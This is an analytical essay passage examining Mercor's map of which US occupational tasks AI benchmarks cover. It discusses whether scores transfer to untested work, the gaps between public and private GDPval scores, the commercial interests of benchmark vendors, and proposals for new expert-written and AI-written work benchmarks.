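2. People can learn how good a model is at a task only by testing it on that task or something close to it.
3. So people know little about how good models are at most American work.

Mercor states the 90% and the conclusion. The assumption about testing is a reconstruction, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

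Usage data also provide some evidence of what a model can do. Anthropic's data from January 2026 included 17.2% of O*NET tasks, more than three times the share that Mercor's benchmarks cover. These data show that people try Claude on a task, but not whether it succeeds. Some answers are obvious without a test. A language model on its own can't repair a roof, so roofers' untested hours add little to the uncertainty about what such models can do.

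The assumption matters most for untested office work. If models' scores on existing benchmarks predict how well they would do that work, Mercor's conclusion is too pessimistic.

### Do results carry over to untested work?

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI compared 17 benchmarks and found a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two benchmarks rank the models identically. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (Another passage on Epoch AI's page swaps the last two figures, probably by mistake.) Part of this agreement comes from the models' ages, because a model from 2025 beats one from 2019 on almost any benchmark.

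*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) analyzes the scores of 96 model configurations on twelve benchmarks. Four of these test professional or agentic work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two tests in which an agent helps a simulated customer. Zhu predicted the models' scores on each of the four from their average on the other eleven benchmarks. This average explained 77% of the variation in scores, while release date and model scale explained 46%.

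This is strong evidence that results carry over between benchmarks, but it is harder to show that they carry over to work no benchmark tests. The eleven benchmarks used to predict each work benchmark always included the other three work benchmarks, and Zhu acknowledges that leaving out all four at once would be a sharper test. Zhu also fitted each prediction rule on models with known scores on the target benchmark, and no such scores exist for a task that no benchmark tests.

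Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, came closer to testing neglected work. They had a language model write prompts for 40 of O*NET's detailed work activities, which are broader than tasks. They had found at least 50 real requests in public chat logs for only half of these activities. The rankings of AI models on the two halves had an average correlation of 0.86, so the models that were best at common uses of AI were mostly also best at the rarer ones.

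One language model wrote all these prompts, which may make the two halves look more alike than the work is. Wan and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.67 between the generated prompts and real requests for the same activities. The correlation between generated prompts and GDPval scores for the same occupation was also 0.67. The type of prompt may therefore affect the ranking at least as much as the type of work.

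### Rankings are easier to predict than success rates

An employer needs to know a model's score as well as its rank, because the top-ranked model can still fail at most of the work. The best model on GDPx scored only 12%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number per model, shows why success rates are harder to predict. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the formula behind it:

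score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how steeply scores rise with capability. The function σ turns the result into a score between 0% and 100%. If capability equals difficulty, the score is 50%.

Ho and colleagues estimated GPT-5's capability at 2.65. With an invented α of 2, the formula gives GPT-5 a score of 79% on a benchmark of difficulty 2 and 33% on one of difficulty 3, so the index alone can't predict the score. A benchmark's difficulty is estimated from models' scores on it, and an untested task has no scores. Someone could guess the task's difficulty from similar tasks, but the guess might easily be wrong by enough to turn a good predicted score into a bad one.

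### Why scores rise together

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the correlations between benchmark scores. Models may have a single underlying ability, so that improving it makes them better at everything. Or developers may improve many separate abilities at the same time, each with its own training data, because customers want all of them. If the second explanation is right, models could improve on every benchmark but much less on untested work, because developers would have less reason to train for it.

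Epoch AI found weak evidence for separate abilities. Claude models tended to do better on agentic benchmarks, and worse on vision and some mathematics, than their general level would suggest. This fits Anthropic's focus on agentic coding, but the pattern was only borderline significant. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) gives a more extreme example, in which scores on a coding test and a general knowledge test had a correlation of just 0.04, even though a single factor explained 90% of the variation across five benchmarks. Some of the paper's correlations are based on as few as five models, so this one could be due to chance.

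There is also evidence that training carries over to tasks it didn't cover. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) reports that models have improved at puzzles from an undisclosed game that developers probably didn't train them on. Models also write programs almost as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. Epoch AI is less sure that training carries over to work that is hard to check.

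Mercor's assumption is therefore too strong for office work that resembles existing benchmarks. A model that leads on tests of legal drafting is probably also among the best at a legal secretary's paperwork. But we can't tell from existing scores how often the paperwork would be correct, and for work that is hard to check, even the ranking of models is uncertain.

### Scores can change while coverage stays the same

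A covered task can also be poorly understood. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, shows that coverage reveals little about scores. It consists of 240 projects, such as animating a product or designing an apartment's interior, that freelancers had completed for paying clients. The freelancers reported spending an average of 29 hours per project. Human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

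When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter about AI research. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026, and Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026. The success rate rose more than sixteenfold in about a year, while the projects' coverage stayed the same.

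The test setup probably caused some of the early failures. Brand and Burnham point out that the first agents had only an hour per project and little of the software they needed. The organizers later gave agents more time and better tools, so the rise in scores overstates how much the models themselves improved.

The Center for AI Safety calls the success rate an "automation rate", but the rate measures performance on finished projects, not how many clients have replaced freelancers with AI. Mercor probably doesn't count the index on its map, because it requires 25 public projects and Brand and Burnham list only ten. One of the most realistic tests of remote work may therefore add nothing to coverage.

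### Public and private versions of GDPval

Scores on public prompts may overstate models' abilities. Mercor has extended GDPval with private prompts and reports how five models perform on each version.

| Model | Public GDPval | Mercor's private extension | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% | 22.7 |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% | 24.2 |
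| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% | 25.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% | 27.4 |

Mercor doesn't explain the gap. Developers may have trained their models on the public prompts or close imitations, which would make the public scores too high. Mercor's private prompts may also be harder, or the grading could differ. Mercor grades the public prompts with a language model instead of GDPval's human experts, but its methodology page doesn't describe the private version. The public scores also depend on how Mercor runs the test. The top score on its separate leaderboard for GDPval's public prompts is 79.9%, lower than four of the five public scores in the table.

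Fable 5 has the lowest public score and the highest private one. The other models may have benefited more from training on the public prompts. But those four are within 1.5 points of each other on the public version, which may no longer separate strong models well. If so, harder prompts could have revealed a real advantage for Fable 5.

Mercor could narrow the cause by testing models released before OpenAI published GDPval in autumn 2025, since their developers could not have trained them on the published prompts. If the older models' scores fell just as much, harder prompts or stricter grading would be the more likely explanation.

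Mercor mainly selects benchmarks with public prompts for its map. Developers can train on those prompts, so the tasks that count as covered may be the ones where scores are most inflated.

### What a score can support

Even an accurate score supports only a narrow claim about work. In *Design and Report Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) ask benchmark makers to state the work activity that the prompts represent, the setting in which the model does it, and the product that is scored. The setting includes the materials, the tools, the model's role and the stage of the work. For example, if a benchmark supplies exactly the right files, its score gives little evidence about whether the model could have found them.

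Hua and colleagues apply this to one prompt each from GDPval, APEX-SWE and OfficeQA Pro, a benchmark of questions about US Treasury documents.

| Prompt | What a good result shows | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval: create a tool for assessing the risk of applicants for federal grants | The model can produce a specified compliance document | Whether the tool works in a real grant review, with approvals and later revisions |
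| OfficeQA Pro: calculate defense spending adjusted for inflation | The model can find and combine the right numbers | Whether it can write an analysis that a colleague could check |
| APEX-SWE: write a script that uploads a file to cloud storage | The model can complete a specified job in a test environment | Deployment, access review, monitoring and undoing a failed change |

Mercor's LLM judge records which tasks a prompt matches, so the map shows the work activity but not the setting or the product being scored. A task gets the same coverage from five prompts with perfect instructions as from five with messy, conflicting files. Mercor could use information it already has about the benchmarks to label each covered task with its setting and scored product.

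Hua and colleagues also recommend separating activities that the scored product requires from those that are only background. This would help Mercor's judge too, since a prompt might mention a client meeting without requiring the model to do anything a meeting involves.

An example from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a benchmark of tax work, shows why the choice of product matters. A client who had moved out of her condo in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The AI agent correctly found that either date would meet the residence requirement for a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. But it didn't warn her that she would stop meeting the requirement around the end of August 2027, which would matter if the sale fell through. A test that scored only the answer to her question would have counted the agent's response as a success.

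### The accounting study and the productivity paradox

In Mercor's own accounting study, a model far outperformed accountants on a test, but that doesn't show it can replace them. Barton gave the four simplified accounting prompts to 12 licensed accountants with an average of five and a half years' experience. They scored about 37% on average, and all scored lower than Claude Opus 5, which scored 100% on all 20 attempts. Opus 5 finished each attempt in under ten minutes and cost $0.21 per grading criterion met, compared with $10.35 for the accountants.

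The study is good evidence that Opus 5 is better and cheaper on these four prompts. Twenty successes in a row would rule out a true success rate below about 86% with 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent. But they were repeated attempts at only four prompts, so they are much weaker evidence about other accounting work. The full APEX-Accounting benchmark is harder, and scores on it can depend heavily on the spending limit. Mercor (2026) found that Claude Fable 5's score rose from about 13% with a limit of $1 per run to 56% with a limit of $50.

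The accountants may be good at their jobs despite their low average. The people who wrote the prompts had expected junior accountants to score only 30%, because the files contained realistic traps and overlooking one number could lose most of the points. The accountants also had no colleagues to ask and didn't know the company. The test favored close attention to files and instructions, which is what models do best, and left out talking to clients and working out what to ask them. Barton therefore doesn't conclude that AI can replace accountants, but expects substantial productivity gains in accounting even if models stop improving.

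Barton notes that AI seems to have added little, if anything, to US productivity growth so far, despite the rapid rise in benchmark scores, and calls this a "trillion-dollar paradox". Wan and colleagues describe the evidence as mixed: several studies of particular workplaces found gains, a few found none, and the effect on the whole economy looks small.

Productivity growth can stay weak even when AI models are strong if people use AI for only a small part of their work. In a hypothetical example, if AI halved the time needed for tasks that take up 10% of working hours, but only a fifth of workers used it for them, it would save 1% of all working time (10% × 50% × 20%). Spread over several years, that would be hard to detect in national statistics. Epoch AI's polling found that people who use AI at work still mostly use it for only part of a task, which suggests that actual use is limited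 too.

Wan and colleagues estimated AI's unused potential by having a language model play a worker who does a task with a chatbot's help. In these simulations, AI saved at least a quarter of the time on 7,159 tasks, but 79% of those tasks had little or no recorded Claude use. The real gap may be smaller, because the simulations may overstate the savings and workers may use other companies' models. The simulations also suggested that, besides physical work and other built-in limits of chatbots, the main obstacles on tasks with small savings were private data and companies' own software. GDPval's tasks involve neither, so a perfect score on it would not show that a model could overcome those two obstacles.

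## Who builds the missing tests, and why

Mercor sells tests and training data, so an occupation without tests is a possible market for it. On the map's main page, Mercor says it hopes to "help fill more gaps" in what people know about AI models, and one of the tabs is "Contact us". This commercial interest is a reason to check the choices behind the map, though it doesn't make the map wrong.

### The business of testing every profession

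In November 2026, a few weeks after the map appeared, Mercor announced that it had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. Brendan Foody, its co-founder and chief executive, explained the plan in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026). He writes, under the heading "Building for every profession", that the US has more than 800 occupations, each with workflows on which nobody has yet evaluated AI models, a gap much like the one the map measures.

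Mercor's valuation had doubled in about a year, and its annualized revenue passed $2 billion in June, according to Riley (2026), in *Mercor raises $750M at $20B valuation*. Mercor has so far worked mostly for leading AI developers. The round also let employees sell shares, and Mercor hasn't said how much of the $750 million is new capital for the company.

Mercor now wants to sell the same services to other businesses. It builds a private benchmark from a customer's own workflows, then uses the results to decide what further training a model needs. Adarsh Hiremath, who runs Mercor with Foody, told customers that a model can do well on a public benchmark and still fail on one company's systems, policies and unusual cases. Private benchmarks could include the private data and company software that GDPval avoids. The map relies mainly on public prompts, so it probably won't include these tests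 and may keep showing gaps in work that Mercor already tests for paying customers.

Public benchmarks help sell these services. Foody describes an industry "playbook" in which a company builds public tests, trains a model to cut costs, and then trains models for its customers.

### Which parts of the map the interest could affect

Mercor gains if the untested share of work looks large, and several of its choices make it larger.

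| Choice | Possible effect | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| 29 benchmarks | A short list leaves more work untested | They can add benchmarks and match the public prompts themselves |
| Five prompts per task | Fewer tasks count as covered | They can switch the map to one prompt |
| Secret APEX prompts | Coverage rises in fields Mercor already tests | Only Mercor can match these prompts |
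| The 90% figure | Physical work makes the gap look larger | They can separate physical from office work using O*NET |

The selection criteria could matter most. They favor realistic, agentic tests that current models do poorly on, which is roughly what Mercor sells.

All these choices have innocent reasons. A threshold of five protects against errors by the LLM judge, and Mercor acknowledges that its list is incomplete. Wang and colleagues, who work at universities, also found that benchmarks neglect large parts of the economy. Mercor's commercial interest is therefore a better reason to doubt the exact size of the gap than its existence.

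It is unclear whether Mercor has published the matches between prompts and tasks. Outsiders who had them could exclude APEX, require matches from two benchmarks or have experts review the tasks near the threshold. Otherwise, they can run their own judge on the public prompts, but if their results differ from Mercor's, they can't tell which matches caused the difference. Mercor already shares APEX-Agents data on Hugging Face, a site for AI models and datasets, and could post the matches there too. For secret prompts, it could list an ID number and the matching tasks but leave out the text.

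### How a test becomes a training target

A new benchmark can change the abilities it measures, because developers can also train models with the kind of work files and rubrics that come with expert-written prompts. They have a model attempt an assignment many times, grade every attempt, and adjust the model to make it more likely to do what earned high grades. In autumn 2025, Foody said of such material: "It's ultimately the same data type for both evaluation and training."

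Mercor sells expert-written data for both training and testing. Mercor's *Off-the-shelf data* advertises more than 50,000 expert-written prompts that developers can license for training, and presents APEX-Agents on the same page. That is about a hundred times as many as the original APEX-Agents had. Training on prompts similar to a benchmark's may raise a model's score. The higher score could then reflect a real improvement at that kind of work, whereas training on the benchmark itself might only teach the model the answers.

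Foody has also said that automation was the purpose of APEX. In the Conversations with Tyler podcast episode *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*, he said that academic tests had little to do with what customers wanted, such as getting a model to "automate a medical diagnosis or a legal draft".

A benchmark can direct research even if its maker sells no training data, because it gives developers a public score to compete on. Wang and colleagues call benchmarks "a primary driver" of agent development. Krier and Wang, in *Benchmarking for Breakthroughs*, describe a similar influence on early language models in subjects from abstract algebra to American history. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) argues that benchmark design determines which abilities AI labs invest in next. Benchmarks may also affect investors. Chan's *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing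 of AI Innovation* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, examines how benchmarks relate to AI financing.

The size of the effect is much harder to determine. Scores usually rise after a benchmark appears, but models are improving at most things anyway. For a better test, researchers could write secret prompts for two similar occupations, then publish a benchmark and training data for only one occupation. A year later, they could compare models' progress on the two sets of secret prompts.

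### Whether faster automation is welcome

If benchmarks speed up automation, Foody thinks that is a reason to build them. He told Fortune (2025) that AI will automate "maybe two-thirds of knowledge work", which would help people cure cancer and go to Mars. In the same interview, he compared this to the decline of farming from 75% of American workers to about 1%, which freed people to do other things.

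Wang and colleagues argue more narrowly that the shortage of benchmarks in management, law and engineering is a missed opportunity, because much of this work is already digital and agents might soon make it more productive. They also worry that focusing on work that is convenient to test steers development away from where it could do the most good.

One reason for caution is speed. The move out of farming took generations, so much of the change could happen as farmers' children chose other work. By contrast, Fortune reported in January 2026 that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had warned that half of all entry-level white-collar jobs would soon disappear. The same article quotes a Mercor worker on "training AI to take my job someday". Mercor describes AI labs and businesses as racing "to automate every task in the economy" and says human expertise is the bottleneck. If Mercor is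 right, the professionals who write prompts are helping to remove that bottleneck.

Benchmark makers can be cautious and still fill the gaps. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* proposes giving more weight to benchmark items that matter more for workers' welfare. A benchmark maker could, for instance, ask legal secretaries which duties they would gladly hand over and test those first. Mercor's map has no such information, so it treats every untested task as an equal gap.

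Both sides assume that a benchmark for a job makes AI better at that job. If abilities mostly carry over from other training, legal secretaries will face automation with or without a benchmark of their work. A benchmark would then do little to speed up automation, but employers could still use it to learn what mistakes a model makes. If progress depends on training data from each field, a new benchmark brings more of the benefits Foody expects and more of the job losses Amodei fears. The evidence that abilities carry over is strongest for office work that resembles existing benchmarks, so a new benchmark would probably matter most for other kinds of office work.

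### Tests written by experts

Tax professionals wrote the 50 assignments and the grading criteria for Surge AI's DAYJOB: Tax, released on 27 October 2026, and each assignment went through three layers of expert review. The assignments cover eight areas of tax work, including small businesses, estates and international tax. They come with 1,789 files in total, with a median of 30 per assignment. In one assignment, a client believes that his company operates only in Alabama, but a log of its crews' jobs lists work in five states, so the company could owe taxes in all of them.

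An attempt passes only if it meets at least 95% of the criteria. Surge AI reports that Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the highest pass rate, 10.8%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 9.6% and Claude Opus 5.5 with 9.2%. If each model made five attempts at every assignment, as Surge AI's account of one case suggests, these rates correspond to 27, 24 and 23 passes out of 250. The differences are too small to show which of the three is best at tax work, but the benchmark is far from saturated.

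Surge AI also sells training data, so it has much the same interest as Mercor. Its earlier DAYJOB releases covered healthcare and finance. If companies like these choose fields where customers will pay for better models, they may add more tests of accountants' and doctors' work long before they test the work of court clerks.

Expert prompts don't seem prohibitively expensive. Mercor says it spent more than $500,000 on the first 200 APEX prompts, or about $2,500 each. At that price, five prompts for each of the 5,806 O*NET tasks that involve computer use would cost about $73 million, a tenth of Mercor's latest funding round. The cost could be lower, because one prompt can match several tasks. It could also be much higher, because the first APEX prompts needed only a written answer, while agentic prompts need realistic files and software.

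Good experts may be harder to find than funding. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito, Zhang and Ansari, 2026) argues that a benchmark is only as valid as the human judgement that went into it, and that such judgement is scarce. As models improve, only the hardest prompts still distinguish between them, and those need the best experts. The paper also argues that private benchmark makers invest too little in making sure a test measures what it should. Esposito is chief economist at micro1, a competitor of Mercor that also supplies experts to AI developers. The claim that experts are scarce suits micro1's business more than the criticism of private benchmark makers does.

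### Tests written by AI

A language model can write tests for many occupations before a customer asks for them. *Self-building benchmarks*, a Brookings working paper by del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025), started with all 2,058 core tasks of 123 occupations in business and finance, computing, and management. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed the materials and tools that an exam for each task would need. Only 149 tasks, or 7%, were suitable for a text-only exam without tools.

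For each of these tasks, a language model wrote instructions, invented materials such as a table of accounts, and produced an answer key and a scoring program. If the answer key scored below 99%, the model had to rewrite the key and the program. After three failed tries, the researchers discarded the exam.

This check catches contradictions between the key and the program but not mistakes they share. If the model gets a tax rule wrong, it may put the same error in both, and the key will still get full marks. An AI that applies the rule correctly would then lose points. del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler acknowledge that the exams need much more validation.

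They gave the exams to 13 models, and the leading ones had median scores of 65–79%. Models released in 2024 averaged 40.5%, and those from 2025 averaged 66%. These scores can't be compared with the 10.8% on DAYJOB: Tax, which gives no credit even for an attempt that meets 94% of the criteria. All 13 models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so current models might already score near the maximum on the exams.

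This method's main advantage is that it starts from the list of tasks instead of from what customers want. But the exams wouldn't count on Mercor's map, because they aren't agentic. A sensible compromise would be for AI to draft assignments with files and tools for neglected occupations, and for people who work in those occupations to correct them. These experts could then spend most of their time on the answer key, where an undetected error does the most damage.

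### What the next benchmarks should test

Wang and colleagues propose three principles for designing benchmarks of work: coverage, realism and granular evaluation.

Coverage means testing neglected but highly digital fields, such as management and law, or testing many fields at once. It also means testing skills that existing benchmarks rarely test, such as interacting with other people. A benchmark for managers might have the model settle a schedule with several simulated employees whose needs conflict. A benchmark that only asked for a written schedule could fill a gap on Mercor's map without testing the hard part of the job.

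A realistic test keeps the context and number of steps of the actual work. Wang and colleagues found that 27.0% of benchmark prompts need only one skill and 32.6% need four or more. They consider human-written prompts the best standard, and say that AI-written ones should at least combine fields and skills as real jobs do. The need to combine skills is a problem for exams that test one O*NET task at a time. A legal secretary may have to find a missing document, ask a client for it and then change a filing, and a model that can do each step separately may still lose track of the overall task.

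Granular evaluation means scoring the steps as well as the final result. Wang and colleagues suggest recording how people do an assignment, then using AI to turn the recordings into checkpoints, since writing checkpoints by hand is expensive. They also propose reporting the most complex work an agent can finish at a chosen success rate, measuring complexity by the number of steps. In DAYJOB: Tax, where roughly 90% of attempts fail, checkpoints could show whether agents go wrong while reading the records, applying the law or writing the advice. A tax firm could then give the agent the steps it does well and leave the rest to its staff.
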